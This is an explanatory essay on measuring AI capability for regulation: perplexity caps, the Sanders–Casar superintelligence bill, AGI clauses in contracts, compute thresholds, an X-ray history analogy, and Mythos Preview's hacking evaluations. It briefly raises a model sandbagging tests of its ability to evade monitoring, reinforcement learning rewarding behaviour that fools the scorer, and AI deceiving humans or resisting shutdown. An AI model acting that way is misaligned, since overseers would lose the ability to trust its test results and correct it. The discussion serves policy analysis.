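GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. The difference arose after pretraining, when OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but comes third on the index, so loss does not even rank finished models by capability.

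Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between the two, scored far higher than GPT-4 on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

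Kaplan's comparison uses a capability index as the standard. Pachocki could reply that an index covers only abilities that someone has thought to test, and that he wants a warning about the others. This is a good reason to watch the loss as well as the benchmarks, but it does not justify a limit based on loss alone. o1 was ahead of GPT-4o whichever index is used, though the size of its lead varies.

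The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a company can raise or lower a model's perplexity by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he warned "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include behaviour that fools the scorer.

He would rather track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, he also suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies and using independent testers, neither of which OpenAI's two essays had mentioned. The three measures would be more informative than loss, but much harder to turn into a single limit. Two of them depend on benchmarks or similar tests, and a model that is good at evading monitoring might deliberately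 do badly on a test of that ability.

### How much would a cap slow things down?

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve at a fixed loss, but not how fast. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the speed from models that anyone can download. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, and fitted an equation of this form to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

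index = a + b × loss + 6.9 × years

The constants a and b and the figure of 6.9 all come from the fit. If two models had the same loss but one came out a year later, the later one would score about 6.9 points higher. That is 52 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent) of the 13.3 points a year that the best downloadable models were gaining as a group.

If the result applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Over two years a capped developer would gain about 14 index points instead of 27. Ivanov does not think this makes the proposal bad, since the cap would still slow progress and might even slow it by the right amount.

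He treats the condition as uncertain because nineteen models are not many, and the strongest closed models may behave differently. He is especially unsure what would happen under a cap, because his data come from a time when developers were free to improve both pretraining and the later stages. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move their money and researchers to the later stages, and the 6.9 might grow. It might also shrink if reinforcement learning soon runs out of things to improve in a model whose pretraining stands still.

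### The drop of 2026

Loss is useful for stating a distance because it has real units. A fall of 0.08 saves the same number of bits per token whether it starts at 0.99 or at 0.76, and zero means perfect prediction, so loss is a ratio scale for the length of a compressed text. If Pachocki's window is the end point, a loss of 0.76 is 0.06 from the near edge and 0.08 from the far edge.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

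The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and recent models have trained on more code, so they could have become better at predicting code without improving equally at everything else. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Ivanov's data are some evidence against Ord's worry, because his main result hardly changed whether he measured loss on web pages, code or a mixture of other texts. But he studied other companies' models, and his result concerns improvement at a fixed loss. Only OpenAI can test its 13 models on another kind of text to see whether the bend remains.

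A second explanation is that the drop is real but not the start of a new trend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If gw is right, the five months above is too short, unless OpenAI solves another such problem. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

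Capability indices show no matching bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that the reason may be that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model can improve by predicting each token better or by making better use of a long chain of reasoning, but only the first lowers the loss. METR published this as a research note, with less review than its usual reports. Perplexity and the capability indices disagree much as the mercury and alcohol thermometers did. Both show progress, but they differ on how much of it came in each year, and nobody has a third measure good enough to correct them.

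### Whose tokens and whose code

A common limit also needs a number that means the same thing at every company, which perplexity currently does not. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token.

Suppose that two models compress a hundred-word passage equally well, and that the values of −ln p add up to 130 for each. One company's software splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other's splits it into 170:

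- the first company reports a loss of 130/130 = 1.00, about the level of GPT-3.5;
- the second reports 130/170 = 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce new mathematics.

Several people at OpenAI replied, correctly, that this is easy to adjust for: dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both companies the same figure. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own graph may lack this adjustment, since GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently than GPT-4 does.

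The choice of text is harder to fix, because each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. Kaplan therefore says that one can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. If the figures are per token, even comparing slopes would be misleading, since a fall of 0.10 at the first company in the example would appear as 0.076 at the second.

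An outside body could keep a secret text and test everybody's models on it, but somebody would have to decide what goes into the text. Researchers had tended to assume that perplexity on one kind of text extrapolates to others, so Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023) developed Paloma, a test that covers 546 kinds of English and code. Ivanov found that his three broad mixtures of text agreed closely, while single datasets agreed less well. A sufficiently varied text might therefore avoid much, though not all, of the arbitrariness of benchmark collections.

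Companies could also cheat, because a cap would give them a reason to make their models score badly, which is easier than making them score well. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler trick would be to multiply all the model's probabilities by 0.9 and spread the remainder over nonsense tokens, which adds −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then score 0.79 and appear not to have reached even the mathematics threshold. It would still rank the sensible tokens in the same order, and its owner could undo the change with one line of code.

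In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to game for this kind of reason. Davidmanheim answered that it is harder to game than most of the alternatives, unless a company sabotages its own score. They are discussing different threats. Loss is hard for an honest company under pressure to fudge by accident, but catching a dishonest company requires an inspector who can examine the model itself and not just the reported figure.

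### Where to put the line

Loss does have something that the sceptics miss in intelligence scores, a law that connects it to another quantity. OpenAI described one in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the final loss and C is the amount of computation used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. OpenAI's engineers fitted a, b and c to smaller models, some trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they predicted its final loss on the company's internal code with high accuracy.

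The last term, c, is the loss that would remain however much computation the company used. Some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer happens to choose for a variable. A fit like this one estimates c only for models built by the same method, so the true floor is unknown, and so is the distance left to reach it. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.23. That is 47 per cent of the way down if the floor is 0.50, and 79 per cent if it is 0.70, in which case models will never get through Pachocki's window. A model at the floor would have found all the patterns in the text, but that is not the point at which superintelligence begins.

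The law also predicts only loss, not the abilities that come with it. When Pachocki's graph appeared, Yudkowsky remarked that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis. Nobody had derived from a theory that fluent conversation would come near 0.99 or new mathematics near 0.76. People matched the abilities to the values afterwards. They can measure loss accurately, but to forecast abilities further along the scale they have two or three such matches and an extrapolation. Pachocki left the abilities blank in his own forecast.

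Pachocki can accept all this and still defend a limit. Developers can apply a limit without knowing how far away superintelligence is, as long as they can recognise when a model has reached the agreed value. If the most surprising abilities come mainly from better compression, as he believes, a developer who cannot predict them has a reason to pause and improve its monitoring before lowering perplexity further. He also asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so Kaplan's examples are a stronger objection to a cap on loss alone than to Pachocki's proposal.

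People already enforce limits on rough proxies. Most American states make it an offence to drive with 0.08 per cent of alcohol in the blood, although two drivers with the same reading may drive very differently and danger does not begin at exactly 0.08. A perplexity limit would need a second limit on what happens after pretraining, because a company can make its model a good deal more capable while the loss stays the same, whereas a driver cannot get much drunker without the reading rising. The alcohol limit also rests on long experience of crashes at different readings. Nobody has any experience of models with a loss of 0.70, so the evidence so far gives no reason to choose between limits of 0.70 and 0.74, except that a limit of 0.74 would stop development sooner.

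## Superintelligence in law and contract: definitions that must decide cases

A court has to decide whether a particular defendant built a particular forbidden system, so it can't leave the details for later, as companies that agree to a perplexity limit can. American courts would have to make such decisions under a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create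 Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

The ban covers any system that meets either of two tests. Under the human-level test, a system is superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. Under the disempowerment test, it is superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

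### Matching people at a broad range of tasks

The human-level test sets a lower bar than most definitions of superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which they described as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Congressional activity on artificial intelligence is heating up* (2020), by the law firm Nixon Peabody, describes an earlier bill that defined "general AI", which is less capable than superintelligence.

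| | How good | Compared with whom | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | greatly exceeds | humans | virtually all domains of interest |
| 2025 Statement's superintelligence | significantly outperforms | all humans | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| 2020 bill's "general AI" | at least as advanced | a person | the range of cognitive, emotional and social behaviours |
| 2026 bill's superintelligence | matches or exceeds | humans | a broad range of domains or tasks |

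The 2026 bill would therefore apply the word "superintelligence" to systems that might not count as general AI under the 2020 bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that people generally use the word for AI beyond AGI. Sanders's office described the target as systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, and the Associated Press used the word "exceeds". Because the summary includes the word "match", a machine that is only as good as people would be illegal under the summary but legal under those descriptions.

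Suppose a prosecutor applied the human-level test to Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. If "human" means the average adult, the prosecutor has a good case, because the model writes better programs, translates more languages and knows more law and medicine. But if it means someone trained for the job, the defence could cite Epoch AI staff, who found that the model did none of their office tasks to the standard they expect of an employee. The same model could therefore be legal or illegal depending on which humans it is compared with, and the summary doesn't specify this.

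A court would need at least:

- a list of tasks that neither side had chosen to suit its case, and a rule for how many make a "broad range";
- results from people on those tasks, under the same conditions as the model, and a decision about which people count;
- tests of the model at its best, with tools and after any cheap retraining, because the ban includes systems that someone could easily modify;
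- evidence of what the defendant knew about the model's abilities.

American judges can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. If a law survives but is still ambiguous, they usually choose the reading that favours the defendant. Congress can give fair notice without experts agreeing on a definition of intelligence, by writing into the law a list of tasks and a group of people for comparison. Developers would then know what to avoid, even if some people thought Congress had chosen badly. This answers the legal version of step 2 that a sceptic could make, that nobody can fairly go to prison for building too much intelligence without an agreed definition of it.

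Today's models would be clearly legal under the Statement's higher bar. Its signatories could also be somewhat vague, since they were asking governments to act and not deciding cases. According to a congressional summary of a different bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), they wanted the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. But an inspector enforcing a ban on *development* at that level would find no superintelligence to test if she visited a laboratory halfway through the work, and by the time one existed, the ban would already have failed.

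### The power to disempower

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes a British bill that relies only on the disempowerment test. The bill would apply to systems that can seriously damage national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The test doesn't mention intelligence or compare the system with a person. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Like most bills from individual MPs, it is unlikely to become law.

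Definitions of this kind come closer to describing what people fear. They also avoid the objections to ranking minds on a single scale, since a machine that can bring down a government is dangerous wherever it ranks. But they may cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. A specialised hacking program that could disable every police computer in Britain might satisfy the British definition even if it could do nothing else. This is a minor flaw if the law's purpose is to prevent the damage, but "superintelligence" is then a misleading title.

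The evidence is a bigger problem. Nobody could test directly whether a system can disempower humanity, because a successful test would mean that it had done so. A court would have to rely on tests of separate abilities, such as breaking into computers, persuading people, copying itself and resisting shutdown, and on experts' opinions about whether these abilities together would let the system overthrow a government. The experts would also need to know what resources to assume, since a million copies with internet access and money might overthrow a government when one copy on a disconnected computer can't.

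On present evidence, a prosecutor would probably fail to prove that Fable 5.2 meets this test. The word "undermining" makes that less certain, because a model that can write convincing political lies in bulk could arguably undermine a government without being able to disempower anyone. Sanders and Casar presumably meant something more serious, and they could make that explicit.

### When the early signs are already here

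The bill deals with the timing problem by also banning systems with early signs of superintelligence. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call, others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

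Schlangen's main criticism is that the sponsors have already described today's AI as having these traits. When they announced the bill, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. METR had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualification. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a prosecutor would only have to prove that a developer knowingly ignored a serious risk of building a forbidden system, not that it intended to build one. An executive's announcement that the company was 80 per cent of the way to AGI could help prove that.

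This criticism is convincing about the listed traits. Read literally, a ban on systems that can deceive humans would even cover a poker program that bluffs. But Schlangen mainly objects that the bill covers too much, and he can do so only because many of its terms are clear enough to apply to real models. His objection doesn't support the idea that a law about superintelligence must be meaningless. Some supporters may also want to stop today's leading models, since the bill would pause advanced development altogether, though Casar said it wouldn't pause all AI.

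Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Laws against possessing explosives do the same, and few people would want those laws to apply only after an explosion.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, replies more generally to such criticism that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert judgment. In medical negligence cases, for example, courts ask other doctors, because no statute lists every mistake that a careful doctor would avoid. Pinsent Masons reports that a British legal taskforce expects the standard of "reasonable skill and care" to change as professionals use more AI, and nobody concludes that the standard is meaningless. Criminal law also relies on expert judgment. Since 1986, American prosecutors have been able to treat a new chemical as an illegal drug if it is "substantially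 similar" to one in its structure and effects, and juries listen to chemists who disagree about whether it is.

Yampolskiy is right that an unclear boundary doesn't make a law unworkable. But the drug law has an advantage, because the chemists compare the new substance with a specific listed drug. An expert on AI would have to compare a model with "human cognitive performance", which covers everyone from a toddler to a Nobel laureate. Expert judgment works better if the law specifies what the experts should judge. The bill's proposed department could do some of this work, since companies would submit their plans to it before development and need its approval before releasing a system. They could then find out whether a system was legal without risking a trial.

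Other objections do not depend on how superintelligence is defined. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus opposes a permanent ban that America adopts alone. He would accept a temporary pause and has long wanted a federal AI agency.

### Dropping the word

Six days after the bill appeared, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". He had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump held a vote on his social network, where 65 per cent of more than 50,000 voters preferred the name to "superior intelligence".

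The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order renamed AI but kept its legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. A spam filter meets this definition, so it counts as super intelligence under the order. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until late November, to propose a new definition to put before Congress.

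The new name was already a technical term for something else, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. So if Trump says that America leads the world in superintelligence and Sanders says that nobody should ever build it, they may seem to disagree about whether it exists. The philosopher David Chalmers, who rebuilt the argument for an intelligence explosion without the word "intelligence", described a test for such cases in *Verbal Disputes* (2011):

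1. Stop using the disputed word.
2. Check whether the two sides still disagree, in other words, about something that was part of the original dispute.
3. If they don't, the dispute was merely verbal. If they do, that remaining disagreement is what they should discuss.

Without the word "superintelligence", Trump is saying that America has the best AI, and Sanders is saying that nobody should build AI that people can't control. These claims are compatible, but no definition will settle the two men's disagreement about whether the government should hold AI companies back.

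Disputes about whether AGI has arrived can be about facts or about what "AGI" means. In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that the company had already achieved AGI because its o1 model was "better than most humans at most tasks". Later that month François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, said that even o1's successor, o3, was not AGI because it still failed at some very easy tasks. Both could be right about the models' abilities, since Kazemi's claim is about most tasks and Chollet's is about a few. They might also have disagreed about whether o1 was better than most people at most tasks, but Chollet's remark doesn't address that, so this dispute was largely about what "AGI" means.

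In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published an essay called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They admitted that the models of the day had many flaws, but compared them to ENIAC, the clumsy general-purpose computer of 1945 that later machines greatly improved on. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that reports of the birth of AGI were greatly exaggerated. Part of this dispute was about how many flaws a system can have and still count as AGI, and that part would disappear if they stopped using the term. But Marcus has long argued that language models are unreliable for reasons that more training of the same kind won't fix, whereas the comparison with ENIAC suggests that the basic design was already right. They would still disagree about this without the term, and later models provide evidence about who is correct.

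The test may need repeating, because the replacement words can also be disputed. If two people argue about "most tasks", they may need to drop that phrase too and list the tasks. Chalmers also thinks that some concepts may be so basic that no other words can express a disagreement about them. "Superintelligence" is not such a concept, because warnings about a system that could overthrow governments, or take over the research that produces its own successors, can be stated without the word. This is a further reason to reject step 4 of the sceptical argument.

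### A definition worth billions

Dropping the word is harder when a contract depends on it. Under OpenAI's 2018 charter, a system counts as AGI only if it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached. The clause was meant to prevent an investor from controlling a technology that OpenAI thought should benefit everyone. It also allowed OpenAI to end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by announcing that a vague definition had been met.

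Press reports in 2024 said that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more precise test the year before, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. METR's *AGI*, a short guide to definitions and possible effects, lists this among definitions based on economic effects. It also lists 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has suggested.

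The profit test is a poor definition of general intelligence. A company could pass it by selling advertisements in a mediocre chatbot, or fail it by giving away a machine that outperforms everyone at everything. But accountants can apply it, and it may have suited the contract better than the charter's definition did. A test's validity depends on what the parties want to know, and this one measures the return Microsoft wanted on its money before it lost its rights.

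In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. The panel was a version of Yampolskiy's solution. The companies published no tests for it to apply, so it had the same weakness as an expert witness in a trial under the Sanders–Casar bill. The experts would have had several respectable definitions to choose from. METR describes one from Google DeepMind that has five levels. The ChatGPT of 2023 already counted as "Emerging AGI" on this scale, while the highest level requires a system to outperform every skilled human.

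The two companies largely gave up on the question in April 2026. Under their new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology makes. They could replace a definition that no one could apply with a date and a sum of money because they were arguing about who gets paid, which they could settle without knowing whether a machine is generally intelligent. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous machine can't substitute a date for a definition in this way.

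### Counting operations

Governments can use a proxy instead, a quantity that they measure in place of the one that matters. The usual choice for AI is training compute, the total number of calculations that a developer performs to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token of training text, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

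That model would be above the European Union's legal threshold but below California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra duties such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A model trained on the same text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold. A 2025 US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also has a compute threshold, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* gives its fine as at least $1 million for each day of violation.

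These laws use compute to decide which developers have to test, report or explain, and none of them bans a model for being too large. A mistake is therefore less serious than it would be under the Sanders–Casar bill, because a developer wrongly covered by these laws has extra paperwork, while one wrongly covered by the bill could face prison.

The advantage of compute over tests of ability is that a developer can calculate it before training begins, which solves the timing problem without anyone having to judge a half-built system. Compute is also measured on a ratio scale, so it is clear what it means for one training run to be twice as large as another. Laws use similar proxies elsewhere. For example, countries let people vote at 18 because age is easier to check than political maturity, even though some sixteen-year-olds are more mature than some adults.

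But voters mature at about the same age in every generation, whereas developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate it falls to a tenth in about 27 months, so by the spring of 2028 developers could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2026 using a tenth of California's threshold. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

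Compute thresholds miss other things even when the methods stand still:

- A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of its ability at a fraction of the cost.
- A model can solve harder problems if it has longer to reason, and operations performed after training don't count towards either threshold.
- The total doesn't show what the model learned. A huge model of the weather and a model that can design viruses could require the same number of operations.

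A law could lower the threshold every year to keep up with better methods, but it would then cover more and more harmless models. A perplexity limit would adjust automatically to more efficient pretraining, but not to improvements made after pretraining.

European regulators treat the threshold as a starting point. A developer above it can try to show that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk, considering factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. The operation count determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the argument, and officials with expert advice judge the capabilities that the count doesn't measure. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definition of a frontier model every year and recommend changes to the legislature, starting by 1 January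 2027.

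## Harm that came before measurement: X-rays and AI hacking ability

Lawmakers who regulate AI by training compute can at least count something, whereas the people who first needed protection from X-rays had to wait more than thirty years for a unit. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in November 1895 and called them X because he did not know what they were, and physicists argued until 1912 about whether they were waves or particles. *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995) describes an attempt, within three months of the discovery, to detect a coin through a man's head, which left him with a bald patch. A month later Thomas Edison complained that his eyes were sore and red, and by the end of the year many people who worked with the rays had burned hands.

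Some early X-ray experimenters found good evidence of the cause without measuring anything. One man exposed his abdomen to the rays for two hours a day and developed pain and diarrhoea. He recovered during a fortnight in the country, fell ill again when he resumed his experiments, and recovered once he shielded himself with lead. This showed that something in his apparatus was making him ill, but not what it was. Other investigators suspected electric charges, particles of platinum from the tube, ultraviolet light or ozone. According to Doll, the general conviction that the rays themselves were responsible dates from 1900, when Robert Kienböck published experiments on rats.

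Some doctors thought the public was worrying too much. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, a talk to a medical society in Denver in February 1898, Stover blamed the burns on poor equipment, long exposures and tubes too close to the patient. He believed that a competent operator with the right electrical machine was in no danger. As evidence, he said he stood in the rays every day and often put his face within a few inches of the tube so that others could see his skull.

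Shorter exposures and more distance do help, so part of his advice was sound. But his own good health proved very little, because the worst injuries develop slowly. Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015), in *Early X-ray workers*, studied people who died of skin cancer from X-rays, several of whom had believed they were insensitive to the rays. On average, chronic skin damage appeared about 8 years after they began the work, cancer or the loss of a finger after about 20, and death after about 30.

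Others died much sooner. Lambert's *Radiation*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, recounts that Edison's assistant Clarence Dally lost an arm and died in 1904. Mihran Kassabian, who taught X-ray treatment in Philadelphia and wrote several books on it, died of burns at 42, according to his obituary, *Dr. Mihran K. Kassabian* (1910). In 1936 the German Röntgen Society put up a monument to 169 people who had died from such work, and a 1959 list added 191 more.

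X-rays are a counterexample to step 4 of the sceptical argument, the claim that what nobody can measure cannot be a danger. By 1900 people knew that X-rays were dangerous, although nobody could measure them yet.

### From reddened skin to the roentgen

The first people who tried to limit X-ray exposure gauged it by whatever reacted to the rays. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, placed a photographic plate outside the tube and accepted the shielding if the plate had not fogged after seven minutes. Doctors used human skin, and defined the erythema dose operationally as the amount of radiation that reddened it.

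Skin reddening is a poor measure of X-ray dose. It can take days to appear, it appears sooner in some people than in others, and small doses don't visibly cause it. So when the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a "tolerance dose" in 1925, an amount that workers could supposedly take indefinitely, he had to calculate it. He used the tube settings, the distance and the hours worked to estimate that staff in shielded rooms were receiving about a tenth of an erythema dose (the dose that reddens skin) a month. None of them seemed to be injured, so he divided by ten for safety and proposed a hundredth of an erythema dose a month.

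In 1928 an international congress adopted the roentgen, which replaced skin with air. One roentgen is the exposure that produces one electrostatic unit of charge in 0.00129 grams of air, or about a cubic centimetre. Two roentgens produce twice the charge, so this is a ratio scale, and an inspector with an instrument can read it in any room. Meinhold, in *The Evolution of Radiation Protection*, shows how committees converted Mutscheller's limit:

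1. An erythema dose is about 600 roentgens.
2. A hundredth of that is 6 roentgens a month.
3. Over 30 days, this comes to 0.2 roentgens a day.

The international committee recommended 0.2 in 1934. Its American counterpart chose 0.1 because one of its leading members, Lauriston Taylor, thought the figures too uncertain. Both numbers were still based on reddened skin and a lack of visible injuries. But with the unit, a hospital in Stockholm and one in Chicago could follow the same limit and check that they were doing so.

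Lambert writes that the lack of an agreed unit was a problem for anyone who wanted effective standards. Some protection was still possible without one. The German Radiological Society published safety rules in 1913. Courts could act too, and *The great Galway x rays case 1904* describes Ireland's first negligence trial over X-rays, held 24 years before the roentgen was adopted as a unit.

Kemerink and colleagues estimated how much safer the work became in those years. They knew the names of the dead from a book of honour, but not how many people had used X-rays, so they borrowed a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the book names 40 people who were working in Germany in a certain year, and 10 of them appear on a congress list of 200. The list then includes about a quarter of the workers, so there were about 800 in all. In Germany between 1905 and 1908, about 220 people a year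 took up the work and 2.8 of them would eventually die of it, a risk of 1.3 per cent. In the United States, the risk was 2.1 per cent for people who started between 1900 and 1903. For those who started in 1896, it was between 10 and 25 per cent, though Kemerink and colleagues call the early figures somewhat speculative.

If these estimates are roughly right, most of the fall in risk came at least twenty years before the roentgen was introduced. Better equipment and more careful habits were enough to prevent the worst exposures. But people could not set common limits, or check exposures too small to redden the skin, until they had that unit.

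Even then, the unit protected only people whose employers or governments used it. In the 1940s and 1950s, shoe shops let children look at the bones of their feet in X-ray machines that could give about one roentgen a minute. At that rate, a child received 0.2 roentgens, the 1934 daily limit for radiation workers, in twelve seconds. Lambert blames much of this misuse on a lack of legal regulation, which Britain introduced only in 1961.

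The limit was also too high. The committees had assumed that a dose too small to cause visible damage was harmless, which is false for cancer. People began to doubt this assumption because of death records. In 1944 a doctor named March compared the membership of the American Roentgen Ray Society with the death notices in medical journals. Leukaemia accounted for 4.57 per cent of 173 deaths among the members and 0.44 per cent among other doctors. About eight members had died of leukaemia where fewer than one would have been normal, and March found this without knowing anybody's dose.

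### What Mythos Preview could do

X-rays injured people before anyone did careful experiments on the harm. The order was different for Claude Mythos Preview, the AI model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. It had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

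Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair their software. It reasoned that other developers would soon have models with the same skills and that defenders needed a head start. It also did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. In October it widened access to its strongest models, in three tiers, for security professionals who qualify.

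So Anthropic restricted the model before anyone was known to have used it in an attack, and without a unit of hacking ability or a definition of intelligence. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, called the question of whether the model was AGI a red herring, because AI can cause harm without being AGI. That is true, but it leaves open how dangerous this model was. The evidence about that came from test scores and effects on real software.

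The scores clearly showed an advance in exploitation. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any puzzles at that level before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model 16. But the simulated company had no defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

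Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review, combined about fifteen such tests into a hacking version of Epoch's capability index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. Sceptics had objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch found that some of them were comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models. On harder tests, the released version of Mythos Preview was well ahead.

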